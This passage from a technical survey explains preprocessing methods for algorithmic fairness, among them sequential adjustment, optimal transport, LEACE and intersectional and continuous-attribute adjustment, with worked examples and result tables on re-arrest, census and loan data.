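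These scores are harder to justify to applicants. Someone with a score of 1 on both tests gets an adjusted second score of 0.33 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. The ranking of applicants can also change within a group. In group 0, an applicant with scores of 0 and 0.5 gets an adjusted second score of 0.83, while one with scores of 2 and 1 gets −1, despite having done better on both tests. The order in which the analyst adjusts the features also matters, because the first feature changes much less than the second.

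Johndrow and Lum compared separate and sequential adjustment in a simulation of 10,000 people, in which group membership changed how strongly the second feature depended on the first. Separate adjustment reduced the difference between the groups' predictions, but one group still had many more very high predictions. Sequential adjustment made the two distributions nearly identical.

For discrete features, Johndrow and Lum break ties at random. Non-owners in group 0 occupy the ranks from 0 to 0.7, so each draws a random rank in that range. Non-owners make up 55% of the whole population, so anyone with a rank above 0.55 counts as an owner. This turns 21% of group 0's non-owners into owners. In group 1, the same procedure turns 25% of owners into non-owners. Both groups end up with 45% owners, and because the feature is binary, it no longer reveals the group.

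To keep individual predictions from depending on one random draw, Johndrow and Lum create 50 adjusted datasets by default and average the predictions. But averaging can bring back the group difference. Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance of repayment for owners and 20% for non-owners. Over many draws, actual owners average 60% in group 0 but 50% in group 1, because a quarter of the draws for group 1's owners turn them into non-owners. A lender with a cutoff of 55% would then approve 30% of group 0 and nobody in group 1, even though both groups have an average prediction of 38%.

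The sequential method also depends on accurate models of each feature's distribution given S and all the features already adjusted. These distributions are very hard to estimate without strong assumptions, so Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, instead adjusted each feature separately and gave up joint independence. They used Swiss administrative data to assign unemployed people to programmes such as computer courses and vocational training. To make their decision rule readable, they translated its cutoffs back into the original units for each group. In their data, making the rule fairer reduced average employment chances only slightly.

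### Re-arrest in Broward County

Johndrow and Lum applied the sequential method to the criminal records from Broward County. They adjusted age, the number of adult prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences, and sex, in that order, to make them independent of race. They estimated the distribution of age directly from the data, modelled the offence counts with regressions suited to data with many zeros, and modelled sex with a logistic regression.

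The random forest's predicted risks had differed widely by race, but after the adjustment their distributions were nearly identical for all races. The AUROC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool used in the county, had an AUROC of 0.70 on these data.

The table shows the results when the model flags everyone with a predicted risk above 50%.

| Measure | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after | Hispanic, before | Hispanic, after |
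|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among people with no new arrest | 24% | 18% | 13% | 22% | 12% | 19% |
| New arrest, among flagged people | 71% | 75% | 67% | 63% | 66% | 65% |
| No new arrest, among people not flagged | 64% | 63% | 68% | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Correct predictions overall | 67% | 67% | 68% | 68% | 67% | 70% |

The false alarm rates in the first row became more similar, but mostly because they rose for white and Hispanic defendants. The gaps in the next two rows widened. Among flagged defendants, Black defendants were 4 percentage points more likely than white defendants to have a new arrest before the adjustment, and 12 points more likely after it.

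Johndrow and Lum put limited weight on all these measures because the measures compare predictions with arrests, not offences. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a model can predict arrests less accurately but crime more accurately. The data cannot show whether that happened here.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible. Fairness methods use it to move every group to a common distribution, the *Wasserstein barycenter*, which minimises the average squared distance that people's features move. They take each group's joint distribution of all features and make these distributions equal, including the correlations between features.

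Lipnick, Tabak and colleagues (2025), in *The Monge optimal transport barycenter problem*, show that for smooth distributions this is equivalent to finding the edited features X̃ that minimise

E‖X̃ − X‖², subject to X̃ being independent of S.

Group-mean adjustment solves the same problem but requires the edited features to be uncorrelated with group membership rather than independent of it. Any edit that makes the features independent also makes them uncorrelated, so it cannot be smaller than group-mean adjustment. When groups differ only by a shift, group-mean adjustment also makes the features fully independent, so the two methods coincide.

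For a single continuous feature, optimal transport is quantile mapping, as Gordaliza and colleagues (2018) point out in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*. For normally distributed features, the common distribution is also normal, and *Conservative Inference for Counterfactuals* (2023) gives its mean as the average of the group means. Shifting each group to that mean therefore leaves only differences in covariance to correct.

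In the example of the two tests, with groups of equal size, the common distribution has uncorrelated scores with a variance of 0.8 each. The method multiplies the sum of the two scores by ⅔ in group 0 and by 2 in group 1, and their difference by 2 in group 0 and by ⅔ in group 1. An applicant with a score of 1 on both tests gets ⅔ on both in group 0 and 2 on both in group 1. As with sequential adjustment, the employer hires 25% of each group. But the mean squared change per person is 0.4, compared with 0.8 for sequential adjustment, and the method treats both tests alike.

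Gordaliza and colleagues give a reason to prefer small changes to the features. Suppose that, within each group, the probability of the outcome changes by at most K per unit of change in the features. The best classifier on the repaired features then has an error rate at most 2√2·K·D higher than the best classifier that uses the original features and S, where D is the root-mean-square change the repair makes to the features. If K is 0.2 percentage points per test point and D is 10 points, the increase is at most 5.7 percentage points. This is an upper bound, so the smallest change need not give the most accurate classifier.

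The main difficulty is computing the common distribution when there are many features. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) compares current algorithms by training a logistic regression on the repaired data. Most algorithms made the regression's decisions fairer. Those that work directly with the data points tended to reduce its accuracy, while those that use neural networks tended to preserve accuracy but left some of the gap between groups. An approximate solution therefore does not necessarily achieve the full equality in the theory.

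Some recent methods also use the outcome. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (2025) proposes moving the features and outcomes together to a common distribution, which also equalises outcome rates in the training data. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that making all features independent of S is stricter than necessary. Only the predictions need to be independent of S, and they can never depend on it more strongly than the features do.

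Sohn and colleagues instead train neural networks to edit both features and outcomes for a particular prediction task. In a simulation, their method balanced accuracy and fairness better than the repairs of Feldman and Gordaliza for three kinds of downstream model. The simulation had a single feature, which differed between two equally likely groups only by a shift, so at full strength both older methods amounted to group-mean adjustment. The relationship between feature and outcome also differed between the groups, and editing the features alone cannot change that. But an institution that tailors the data to one task loses the guarantee that any model trained on them for any purpose will satisfy demographic parity.

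### Partial repair

Like Fairlearn's alpha setting, Feldman and colleagues' method allows a partial repair, which moves each value a fraction λ of the way to its repaired value. Gordaliza and colleagues show that this can fail badly. Suppose group 0's scores are spread evenly between 40 and 50 and group 1's between 90 and 100. A full repair moves both groups to the range from 65 to 75. An 80% repair moves group 0 to 60–70 and group 1 to 70–80, so the groups still do not overlap, and a cutoff of 70 accepts all of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

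They propose a random repair instead, which gives each person the fully repaired features with probability λ and otherwise keeps the original ones. The acceptance rates of two groups can then differ by at most 1 − λ under any decision rule, or 20 percentage points when λ is 0.8. But chance then affects who gets accepted. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) warns that randomisation may be impractical for loans, because an applicant could get a different result by applying again.

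### LEACE without labels

All the methods so far need to know a new person's group. *LEACE* needs S only in the training data, to estimate how the features vary with it. With two groups, it replaces the feature vector x with

x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the overall mean, δ is the difference between the group means, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Group-mean adjustment subtracts δ multiplied by S − P(S = 1). LEACE replaces S − P(S = 1) with the fraction, a weighted sum of the features that has the same average in each group. The group means therefore become equal, without the risk of adding information about S.

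But it removes more of the original information. With a single feature, the formula gives everyone the overall mean, so all six applicants from the interview example would get a test score of 70. The total squared change would be 1,000 instead of 600, and the test would be useless for comparing applicants.

Other features can preserve some of the lost information. Suppose the university also records an essay mark with the same average in both groups. LEACE leaves the essay mark unchanged and replaces the test score with the best linear prediction of it from the essay mark. If the two are closely related, little information is lost. The method therefore suits data with many related features, such as the numbers inside a neural network. With two groups, it removes only one direction out of hundreds in such data.

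LEACE makes the smallest change of any edit that is linear apart from a constant and does not use S. EleutherAI also derived Free Form LEACE, the smallest edit when any function of the features is allowed. It replaces the linear weighted sum with one based on f(x), the probability that someone with features x belongs to each group.

For the six applicants, the probability of belonging to group 1 is 0 at scores of 50 and 60, ½ at 70, and 1 at 80 and 90. The edit turns 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 into 65, 75, 70, 65 and 75. Both groups then average 70, and the total squared change is 900. But the applicant from group 0 who scored 60 now ranks above the one who scored 70, which a university would find hard to defend. EleutherAI also notes that f(x) is difficult to estimate when there are many features, although a neural network trained on a large dataset might be able to estimate it.

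### What each method equalises and needs

The entries describe what each method equalises when its estimates are accurate.

| Method | Equal across groups | Data needed to fit the method | Needs a new person's S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-mean adjustment | The average of each feature | Each feature's mean in every group | Yes |
| Quantile mapping | The whole distribution of each continuous feature, taken separately | Each feature's distribution in every group | Yes |
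| Median repair (Feldman and colleagues) | The whole distribution of each continuous feature, taken separately | Each feature's distribution in every group, with enough people in the smallest group | Yes |
| Sequential adjustment (Johndrow and Lum) | The joint distribution of all features, before averaging over random draws | A model of each feature given S and the features already adjusted | Yes |
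| Optimal transport | The joint distribution of all features, if continuous | The joint distribution of the features in every group | Yes |
| LEACE without labels | The average of each feature | The features' means and covariances, and their covariances with S | No |
| Free Form LEACE | The average of each feature | The same covariances with S, and the probability of each group given the features | No |

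## Continuous, multiple and unrecorded sensitive attributes

Group-mean adjustment is easiest when there is one sensitive attribute with a few categories and the institution knows everyone's category. But an institution may want to adjust for several attributes at once, some attributes are continuous, and many institutions do not record the attributes they want to adjust for.

### Race and sex together

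An analyst who wants to adjust for race and sex can treat each combination of the two as a group, or *cell*, and subtract each cell's mean. The analyst can instead estimate one effect for race and one for sex and subtract both. Suppose four cells of equal size have average savings of $10,000, $20,000, $20,000 and $50,000.

| Race | Sex | Original mean | Prediction from separate effects | Adjusted mean, separate effects | Adjusted mean, full cells |
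|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 25 |

The overall mean is 25. Race group 0 averages 15 and race group 1 averages 35, so the race effects are −10 and +10. The sex effects are the same. For the poorest cell, the separate effects give a predicted mean of 25 − 10 − 10 = 5. The adjustment subtracts this prediction from the cell's actual mean of 10 and adds the overall mean of 25, which gives 30.

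Removing separate effects for race and sex leaves both races and both sexes with an average of 25, so an audit by race or by sex would find no difference. But two cells average 30 and two average 20, and the cell that was poorest is now above the overall mean. This happens because the attributes interact. Race group 1 averages 10 more than race group 0 among people of sex 0 and 30 more among people of sex 1, but the separate-effects method subtracts a gap of 20 for both.

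In a least-squares regression with a constant, the residuals average zero in any group that has its own indicator among the predictors. Indicators for race and sex therefore equalise the means by race and by sex, but equalising the means across combinations of race and sex requires an indicator for each combination. Given one column for race and one for sex, Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover removes only their separate effects.

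Equalising the cell means also equalises the mean of every larger group made up of those cells. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 cells, but 59,048 groups if we also count those defined by only some of the attributes, such as all women or all women over 60. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves a similar result for *differential fairness*, a standard that limits the ratio between the outcome rates of any two cells. Equalising the larger groups does not, in general, equalise the cells, although *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) identifies conditions under which fairness for each attribute separately is enough. For group means, it is enough that the attributes do not interact.

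Even without an interaction, the analyst has to estimate the effects of the attributes together. Suppose a feature averages 0 for people in group 0 on both race and sex, and being in group 1 on either attribute adds 20. Suppose also that 40% of people are in group 0 on both attributes, 40% are in group 1 on both, and 10% are in each of the two mixed combinations. The race groups then average 4 and 36. If the analyst subtracts the race means, restores the overall mean and then does the same for sex, the race groups average 23.8 and 16.2, because the second step undoes part of the first. If the analyst instead estimates both effects in a single regression, subtracts them and restores the overall mean, all four combinations average 20.

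### Linear orthogonalization

He, Burghardt and Lerman (2019), in *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization*, give a general procedure for separate effects. They treat each column of the data as a vector with one entry per person. Once every column has a mean of zero, two columns are uncorrelated exactly when their vectors are perpendicular. The procedure turns the sensitive columns into perpendicular vectors of length 1, p̄₁, p̄₂ and so on, and replaces each feature x with

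r = x − (p̄₁·x)p̄₁ − (p̄₂·x)p̄₂ − …

With multiple sensitive attributes, the method replaces each feature with its residual from a least-squares regression on all the sensitive columns together. An attribute with k categories needs k − 1 indicator columns, while a continuous attribute is used as is.

He, Burghardt and Lerman present this as an alternative to Johndrow and Lum's sequential method, which has to estimate distributions within every cell. Each extra yes/no attribute doubles the number of cells, but adds only one column to the linear method. On a census dataset with 45,000 people and 103 features, the calculation took less than 200 milliseconds. The linear method needs less computation because it ignores interactions between attributes. In the savings example, it therefore also leaves means of 30, 20, 20 and 30, unless the analyst adds a column for the product of race and sex.

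He, Burghardt and Lerman tested whether the predictions of models trained on the new features revealed people's group. In the census data, always guessing the larger group is right for 67% of people. An adversary who saw the predictions of a logistic regression did no better. The adversary was right for 72% of people with the predictions of a random forest and 73% with those of a support vector machine. They suggest removing nonlinear correlations as future work.

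### The price of full cells

When every combination of attributes has its own cell, the cells soon contain few people. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt*, a study of who receives welfare benefits, combines two genders, three age groups, 15 migration backgrounds and two levels of education, which makes 180 cells. If 1,800 people were spread evenly over them, each cell would have ten people. If a feature had a standard deviation of 15 within each cell, each cell's mean would have a standard error of 4.7. Estimating a separate effect for each attribute would require only 19 numbers instead of 180 and reduce the typical error from noise to about 1.5, but would add error from any interactions left out. Real populations are much less even, and some cells would contain one person or nobody.

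The cells still have exactly equal means in the training data, but if the mean subtracted from a cell is 5 points too high by chance, every new applicant from that cell wrongly loses 5 points. For this reason, *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns against simply turning every combination of attributes into a new protected attribute.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term *fairness overfitting* for models that lose accuracy by correcting differences that are only noise. It proposes counting each difference as the end of its confidence interval nearest zero, or as zero if the interval includes zero. A difference with an interval from 3 to 13 points counts as 3, and one with an interval from −2 to 18 counts as zero. The proposal concerns audits and penalties during training, but full-cell adjustment is also prone to fairness overfitting because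 it corrects every difference between sample means, however uncertain.

*Shrinkage* is a compromise between full cells and separate effects. The analyst starts with the separate effects and adds only part of each cell's deviation from them. In a standard multilevel model, that part is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true interactions, σ is the standard deviation within a cell and n is the number of people in the cell. If τ is 5 and σ is 15, the adjustment uses 92% of the deviation in a cell of 100 people, 50% in a cell of nine and 10% in a cell of one. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt* uses shrinkage of this kind to avoid false findings about small groups. For fairness it has a cost, because a small group with a real and unusual disadvantage keeps most of it.

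*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) proposes protecting each attribute separately, plus only those combinations that are large enough to estimate. The adjustment would then regress each feature on indicators for race, sex and the large combinations of the two, which again leaves the smallest groups with the least protection.

### Age and other continuous attributes

Few people in a dataset may share an exact age, and every person may have a different value for a more finely measured attribute, such as family income. The analyst therefore has to replace the group means with a regression that predicts the feature from the attribute.

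A straight line is the simplest choice, but incomes tend to rise during a career and fall in retirement. Suppose that equal numbers of applicants are 25, 45 and 65 years old, with average incomes of $30,000, $60,000 and $42,000.

| Age | Average income | Prediction from the line | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 38 | 36 |
| 45 | 60 | 44 | 60 |
| 65 | 42 | 50 | 36 |

The line rises by 0.3 per year, and subtracting it removes the difference between the youngest and the oldest. The adjusted income is uncorrelated with age, but the 45-year-olds are still 24 above the average of the other two ages, and a lender with a cutoff of 50 would still favour them.

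If the analyst adds the square of age to the regression, the curve passes through all three averages, and the average adjusted income at every age becomes 44. With more ages, a more flexible curve may be necessary. Even the right curve equalises only the averages, so incomes may still be more spread out at some ages than at others.

The analyst can also divide age into bands and subtract each band's mean, as *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) suggests for continuous attributes. Bands can capture a curved relationship with age, but they create jumps at their edges. If average income rises by $1,000 per year of age and the bands are ten years wide, the adjusted income of someone whose actual income hasn't changed falls by $10,000 on their fortieth birthday. Narrower bands make the jumps smaller but the means noisier.

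Yes/no features also reveal more about the sensitive attribute when it is continuous. If homeownership rises by one percentage point per year of age, a straight-line adjustment shifts the zeros and ones by a different amount at every age. A flexible model could then recover each person's exact age from the adjusted homeownership column.

### Orthogonal to Bias

Chen and Zhu (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias*, give a condition under which subtracting a straight-line fit is enough. If the features and the sensitive attributes are *jointly normal*, meaning that every weighted sum of them is normally distributed, then removing the correlation between them also makes them independent.

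For one feature a and one attribute s, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the joint density is proportional to

exp[−(a² − 2ρ·a·s + s²) / (2(1 − ρ²))],

where ρ is their correlation. The term 2ρ·a·s is the only one that links the two. When ρ is zero it disappears, and the density becomes exp(−a²/2) · exp(−s²/2), a product of one factor for a and one for s, so the two are independent. Joint normality rules out the problems in the income example, because it implies that the feature's average follows a straight line in s, with the same spread around the line everywhere.

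The variables must be jointly normal, not just normal separately. Let S be normal with mean zero, and let A equal S or −S depending on a coin toss. Both are normal and their correlation is zero, but A reveals S except for its sign. Chen and Zhu argue that standardising the data brings them closer to the assumption, but standardising changes only the mean and the scale, so a skewed income distribution stays skewed. A categorical attribute such as race can never be jointly normal with a feature that depends on it, so for race the adjustment has to be justified by the additive condition instead.

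Counterfactual fairness also requires more than the theorem states. The proof concludes from independence in the data that changing S would not change the features, but this does not follow, as the reversed model of test scores showed. The conclusion holds for the linear equations in Chen and Zhu's appendix, which meet the additive condition because the attribute only adds to the feature.

Chen and Zhu's algorithm, *Orthogonal to Bias*, first replaces the features with a simplified copy that keeps only the k directions in which the data vary most. It then subtracts the part of that copy that a linear regression on the sensitive attributes predicts. The method comes from *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelking*. If k equals the number of features, the copy is the data itself and the method is ordinary regression adjustment. On criminal records from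 Broward County with five features, they found that accuracy rose from 54% to 57% as k rose from 3 to 5, and the decisions were also fairest at k = 5. With race recorded as a yes/no attribute, the method at k = 5 is the same as group-mean adjustment.

The paper also tests its method on continuous sensitive attributes. A neural network generates versions of each case with different values of the sensitive attribute, S, and unfairness is the average change in predictions. On data about violent crime in American communities, where S was the share of residents from one ethnic group, unfairness was 0.235 for an ordinary model and 0.105 for the paper's method. Training the predictor against an adversary brought it below 0.01 with a similar prediction error.

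In a simulation of car insurance prices, the measure fell only from 0.141 to 0.131. Chen and Zhu built this simulation to satisfy joint normality, so the theory predicts almost no remaining unfairness. The generated counterfactuals are probably inaccurate here, which also makes the crime result harder to interpret.

### When nobody records the attribute

Like group-mean adjustment, all these regressions require S for every new applicant. But the institution may never have asked for it, applicants may have declined to give it, or the law may forbid using it.

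Published tests can make this requirement easy to overlook. In the simulations of *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*, predictions for the test data have exactly zero correlation with the group because the researchers adjusted the test data with a separate regression, which required the group of every test case.

If S is available for training but not for new cases, LEACE can still equalise the averages. Full demographic parity is harder. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) describes the problem as drastically different once S is not an input. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, derive the form of the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity for two groups without using S directly. It depends on the features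 through only two quantities: the expected outcome, and

P(S = 1 | features)/p₁ − P(S = 2 | features)/p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. In other words, the best predictor guesses each person's group and uses the guess. It may therefore give weight to a feature that is irrelevant to the outcome, merely because it helps to identify the group, and it can change the order of people within a group.

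### Estimating groups with a mixture model

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, consider the harder case in which S is missing from the training data as well. They proceed as follows:

1. Choose features that probably differ between the groups, such as marital status when the attribute is gender.
2. Fit a *mixture model*, which assumes that the data come from several hidden groups, each with its own distribution of these features. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating each person's group probabilities and re-estimating the groups' distributions.
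3. Regress every feature on the estimated probabilities and keep the residuals.
4. Train the downstream model on the residuals, with a limit or a penalty on how strongly its predictions depend on the estimated groups.

Suppose the model finds two groups of equal size whose scores are normally distributed with means of 60 and 80 and a standard deviation of 10. Someone who scores 70 has a 50% probability of belonging to the higher-scoring group, and someone who scores 80 has an 88% probability.

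The data may not determine the groups. With two groups and a single yes/no feature, the model has three unknowns (the size of one group and the rate of "yes" in each), but the data provide only one number, the overall rate of "yes". It takes at least three such features to provide as many numbers as there are unknowns, and Lin and Booth note that even this does not guarantee a unique answer. The groups the model finds may also reflect a different attribute from the intended one. If marital status and income differ more sharply by age than by gender, for example, the model may find age groups.

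Even a correct model can reliably identify people's groups only if the groups are far apart. With one normally distributed feature and two groups of equal size, the means must differ by 3.3 standard deviations for 95% of guesses to be right. If they differ by one standard deviation, the best possible guess is right 69% of the time.

### How much predictive power the adjustment costs

Lin and Booth also derive how much predictive power the adjustment removes, assuming that the true groups are known. Let a feature be x = μ·S + e, where S is 1 for a share p of people and 0 for the rest, and let the outcome be y = β₀ + β₁·x + ε. In a large sample, the share of the outcome's variance that the original feature explains is

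R²_X = β₁²·(p(1 − p)μ² + σₑ²) / [β₁²·(p(1 − p)μ² + σₑ²) + σ_ε²],

where σₑ² and σ_ε² are the variances of e and ε. After the adjustment, it is

R²_U = β₁²·σₑ² / [β₁²·(p(1 − p)μ² + σₑ²) + σ_ε²].

The difference is the share of the outcome's variance due to the gap between the group means. For example, if the groups are of equal size, their means differ by 20 points, the standard deviation within each group is 10, β₁ is 1 and σ_ε² is 50, then the gap and the differences within groups each add 100 to the outcome's variance. The explained share therefore falls from 200/250 = 80% with the original feature to 100/250 = 40% with the adjusted one. As the gap grows, the explained share approaches 100% for the original feature and 0% for the adjusted one.

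### Results with estimated groups

On real data, the mixture model identified the groups only moderately well. Its AUROC (0.5 is random guessing) was 0.70 for gender in census records, 0.62 for race in criminal records and 0.57 for gender in heart measurements. The table compares the resulting predictions with those of other methods. The error-rate gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. All gaps are in percentage points.

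| Data | Method | Accuracy | Error-rate gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Ordinary model | 85.6% | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| Income | Constraint using true gender | 84.5% | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Income | Dropping features related to gender | 80.1% | 12.4 | 7.1 |
| Income | Lin and Booth | 83.7% | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Re-arrest | Ordinary model | 68.1% | 24.2 | 17.1 |
| Re-arrest | Constraint using true race | 67.4% | 15.4 | 12.2 |
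| Re-arrest | Dropping features related to race | 59.5% | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Re-arrest | Lin and Booth | 67.8% | 13.0 | 13.2 |

The method seems to do about as well as one that uses the true groups. But for their own method, Lin and Booth replace the parity gap with a difference between the *estimated* groups, so the values in the last column are not directly comparable. They acknowledge that errors in the estimated groups may limit how well the method protects the real ones.

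A short calculation shows how large this problem can be. Let q be the estimated probability of belonging to group 1, and let δ be the gap between the true groups' means for some feature. Assume the feature is related to q only through the true group. Then Cov(A, q) = δ·Cov(S, q), and the residual from a regression on q satisfies

Cov(A′, S) = δ·Var(S) − δ·Cov(S, q)²/Var(q) = δ·(1 − r²)·Var(S),

where r is the correlation between S and q. The adjustment therefore leaves a gap of δ·(1 − r²). If it uses yes/no guesses that are right for 85% of people in two equally large groups, r is 0.7 and 51% of the gap remains. An AUROC of 0.70 corresponds to an r² of about 0.12 if the groups are equally large and the scores behind the guesses are normally distributed with equal spread. In that case, 88% of the gap remains.

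The features the model used to estimate the groups have the opposite problem. If one such feature supplies all the information about S and the groups overlap a lot, q is almost a linear function of that feature. Regressing the feature on q then removes nearly all of it, including the differences between people in the same group.

The penalty in the final step can reduce the dependence on q further, but it cannot detect differences between the true groups that q misses. An institution would have to record the attribute for at least a sample of people to measure those differences. With a large enough sample, it could also use LEACE to equalise the true groups' averages.

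## Measured effects on fairness and accuracy

On real data, group-mean adjustment works well with logistic regression and poorly with more flexible models. In the studies by Chen, Wang and their colleagues, it removed most of the measured unfairness of logistic regressions and lowered their accuracy by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points. Decision trees and tabular foundation models often treat the groups no more equally after the adjustment, and sometimes much less equally.

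### Two measures of unfairness

Chen and colleagues use two measures of counterfactual unfairness. The *CF-metric*, which they also used for the simulated bank, assumes that everyone would keep their rank. For each person i, it uses quantile mapping to find âᵢ(s), the feature values at the same ranks in group s, and compares the resulting predictions:

max over r, t of (1/N) · Σᵢ |p(r, âᵢ(r)) − p(t, âᵢ(t))|

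p(s, a) is the predicted probability for a member of group s with features a, after any preprocessing, and N is the number of people in the test data. The CF-metric is the average change in a prediction when people move from one group to another, for the pair of groups where this change is largest.

As in that simulation, this favours quantile mapping. In the coaching example, group-mean adjustment gave scores of 60, 70 and 80 at the three ranks in group 0, and 50, 70 and 90 in group 1. If each point adds one percentage point to the chance of admission, the CF-metric is (10 + 0 + 10)/3 = 6.7 percentage points. For quantile mapping it is zero, and it would be zero with any continuous features and any downstream model, even if real people would not have kept their ranks.

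The *CF-bound* relaxes this assumption. It compares each person's prediction with the average prediction for a random sample of people from another group who rank similarly on every feature. The CF-bound is the largest of these differences, so one unusual person can determine it. Chen and colleagues count ranks as similar if they are within five percentile points (δ = 0.05), so an applicant at the 60th percentile for salary is compared with people between the 55th and 65th percentiles. Even a perfectly fair predictor can have a CF-bound above zero, because people with similar ranks still have slightly different features.

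### A lender's past decisions

Chen and colleagues' largest dataset contains 203,656 applications to a company that gives short-term loans to young salaried workers. Besides age, gender and salary, the company collected data from applicants' phones, such as the number of apps, calls and contacts. Chen and colleagues divided the applicants into four groups by gender and by whether they were younger than 28.

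The logistic-regression test was first applied to the lender's own decisions, using the quantile-mapped features. The p-value for group membership was almost zero, but in a sample this large even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the gaps matters more. For applicants with average features, the estimated chance of approval was 92.4% for younger women, 89.9% for younger men, 94.8% for older women and 94.6% for older men. Younger men were therefore almost twice as likely to be refused as older women.

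A lender can fail this test without looking at age or gender. For example, a lender who considered only salary would fail if salaries differed between the groups.

### Results on three datasets

Chen and colleagues then trained logistic regressions to predict the lender's decisions, whether people in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000, and whether defendants in the COMPAS data from Broward County reoffended within two years. In Adult and COMPAS, the sensitive attributes were sex and race. Of the four models in the table, only the unadjusted one uses them as inputs.

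| Data | Method | CF-metric | CF-bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Unadjusted model | 0.0392 | 0.1644 | 0.8751 |
| Loans | Unawareness | 0.0130 | 0.1401 | 0.8749 |
| Loans | Group-mean adjustment | 0.0011 | 0.1327 | 0.8742 |
| Loans | Quantile mapping | 0.0007 | 0.1227 | 0.8742 |
| Adult | Unadjusted model | 0.2779 | 0.9152 | 0.7612 |
| Adult | Unawareness | 0.2338 | 0.8421 | 0.7604 |
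| Adult | Group-mean adjustment | 0.0228 | 0.7151 | 0.7594 |
| Adult | Quantile mapping | 0.0022 | 0.7470 | 0.7599 |
| COMPAS | Unadjusted model | 0.2274 | 0.6087 | 0.5744 |
| COMPAS | Unawareness | 0.1406 | 0.5892 | 0.5726 |
| COMPAS | Group-mean adjustment | 0.0054 | 0.4854 | 0.5599 |
| COMPAS | Quantile mapping | 0.0027 | 0.4007 | 0.5607 |

Unawareness alone reduces the CF-metric by two thirds on the loan data but by only a sixth on Adult, because Adult's remaining features account for most of the difference between the groups. Group-mean adjustment reduces the CF-metric by more than 90% on all three datasets.

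The loss in accuracy looks negligible on the loans, at nine more wrong decisions per 10,000. But a model that ignored the features altogether might do almost as well. Chen and colleagues draw each decision at random from the predicted probability. If the lender approved 93% of applicants, which would fit the estimates above, a model that gave everyone a 93% chance would be right 0.93² + 0.07² = 87% of the time, almost as often as any model in the table.

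The random draws also make the accuracies hard to compare with those in other studies. If someone has an 80% chance of a high income and the model estimates this correctly, always predicting a high income is right 80% of the time, while randomly predicting a high income with 80% probability is right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

On COMPAS, the adjustment lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. This is about a fifth of the unadjusted model's advantage over chance, which is at most 7.4 points, since coin tosses would be right half the time.

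### Which preprocessing method is fairer?

Quantile mapping has the lower CF-bound on the loan and COMPAS data, but group-mean adjustment has the lower one on Adult. Chen and colleagues conclude from the high bounds on Adult that its features probably violate the conditions for both methods, so neither achieves counterfactual fairness. Some of these features, such as occupation and marital status, have no natural order, which makes a person's rank hard to interpret.

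The ranking of the two methods also depends on the tolerance. These are their CF-bounds for different values of δ:

| Data | Method | δ = 0 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Group-mean adjustment | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Adult | Quantile mapping | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS | Group-mean adjustment | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| COMPAS | Quantile mapping | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

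On Adult, quantile mapping has a smaller bound than group-mean adjustment at the two smallest tolerances and a larger one at the two largest. On COMPAS, group-mean adjustment has the smaller bound only when ranks must match exactly (δ = 0). These results are too unstable to show which method is fairer. Both methods have smaller bounds than the unadjusted model in every case except quantile mapping on COMPAS at δ = 0.

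Kusner and colleagues' residual method scores almost the same as the adjustment. On Adult, both have a CF-metric of 0.0228 and an accuracy of 0.7594. The two models' inputs differ only by the constant E[A], which a logistic regression can absorb into its intercept, so both models can make the same predictions. Their CF-bounds differ slightly at δ = 0.05 (0.7166 and 0.7151 on Adult), probably because the comparison uses random samples. At δ = 0, the two bounds are identical on all three datasets.

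### Wang and colleagues' results on Adult

Wang and colleagues had already compared the residual method with their own algorithm on the Adult data. Because the residual method is equivalent to group-mean adjustment in a logistic regression, its results in the table also apply to the adjustment. Both gaps are the advantaged group's average predicted chance of a high income minus the disadvantaged group's, in percentage points. The other features stay fixed in the first gap but change with group membership in the second. The divergence measures how far apart the groups' distributions of predictions are, and is zero when they are identical.

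| Method | Gap, features fixed | Gap, features changed | Divergence (× 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted model | 2.5 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 78.6% |
| Unawareness | 0 | 14.8 | 12.2 | 77.3% |
| Residual method | −14.8 | 0 | 5.3 | 75.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' algorithm | −9.1 | 0 | 1.5 | 77.1% |

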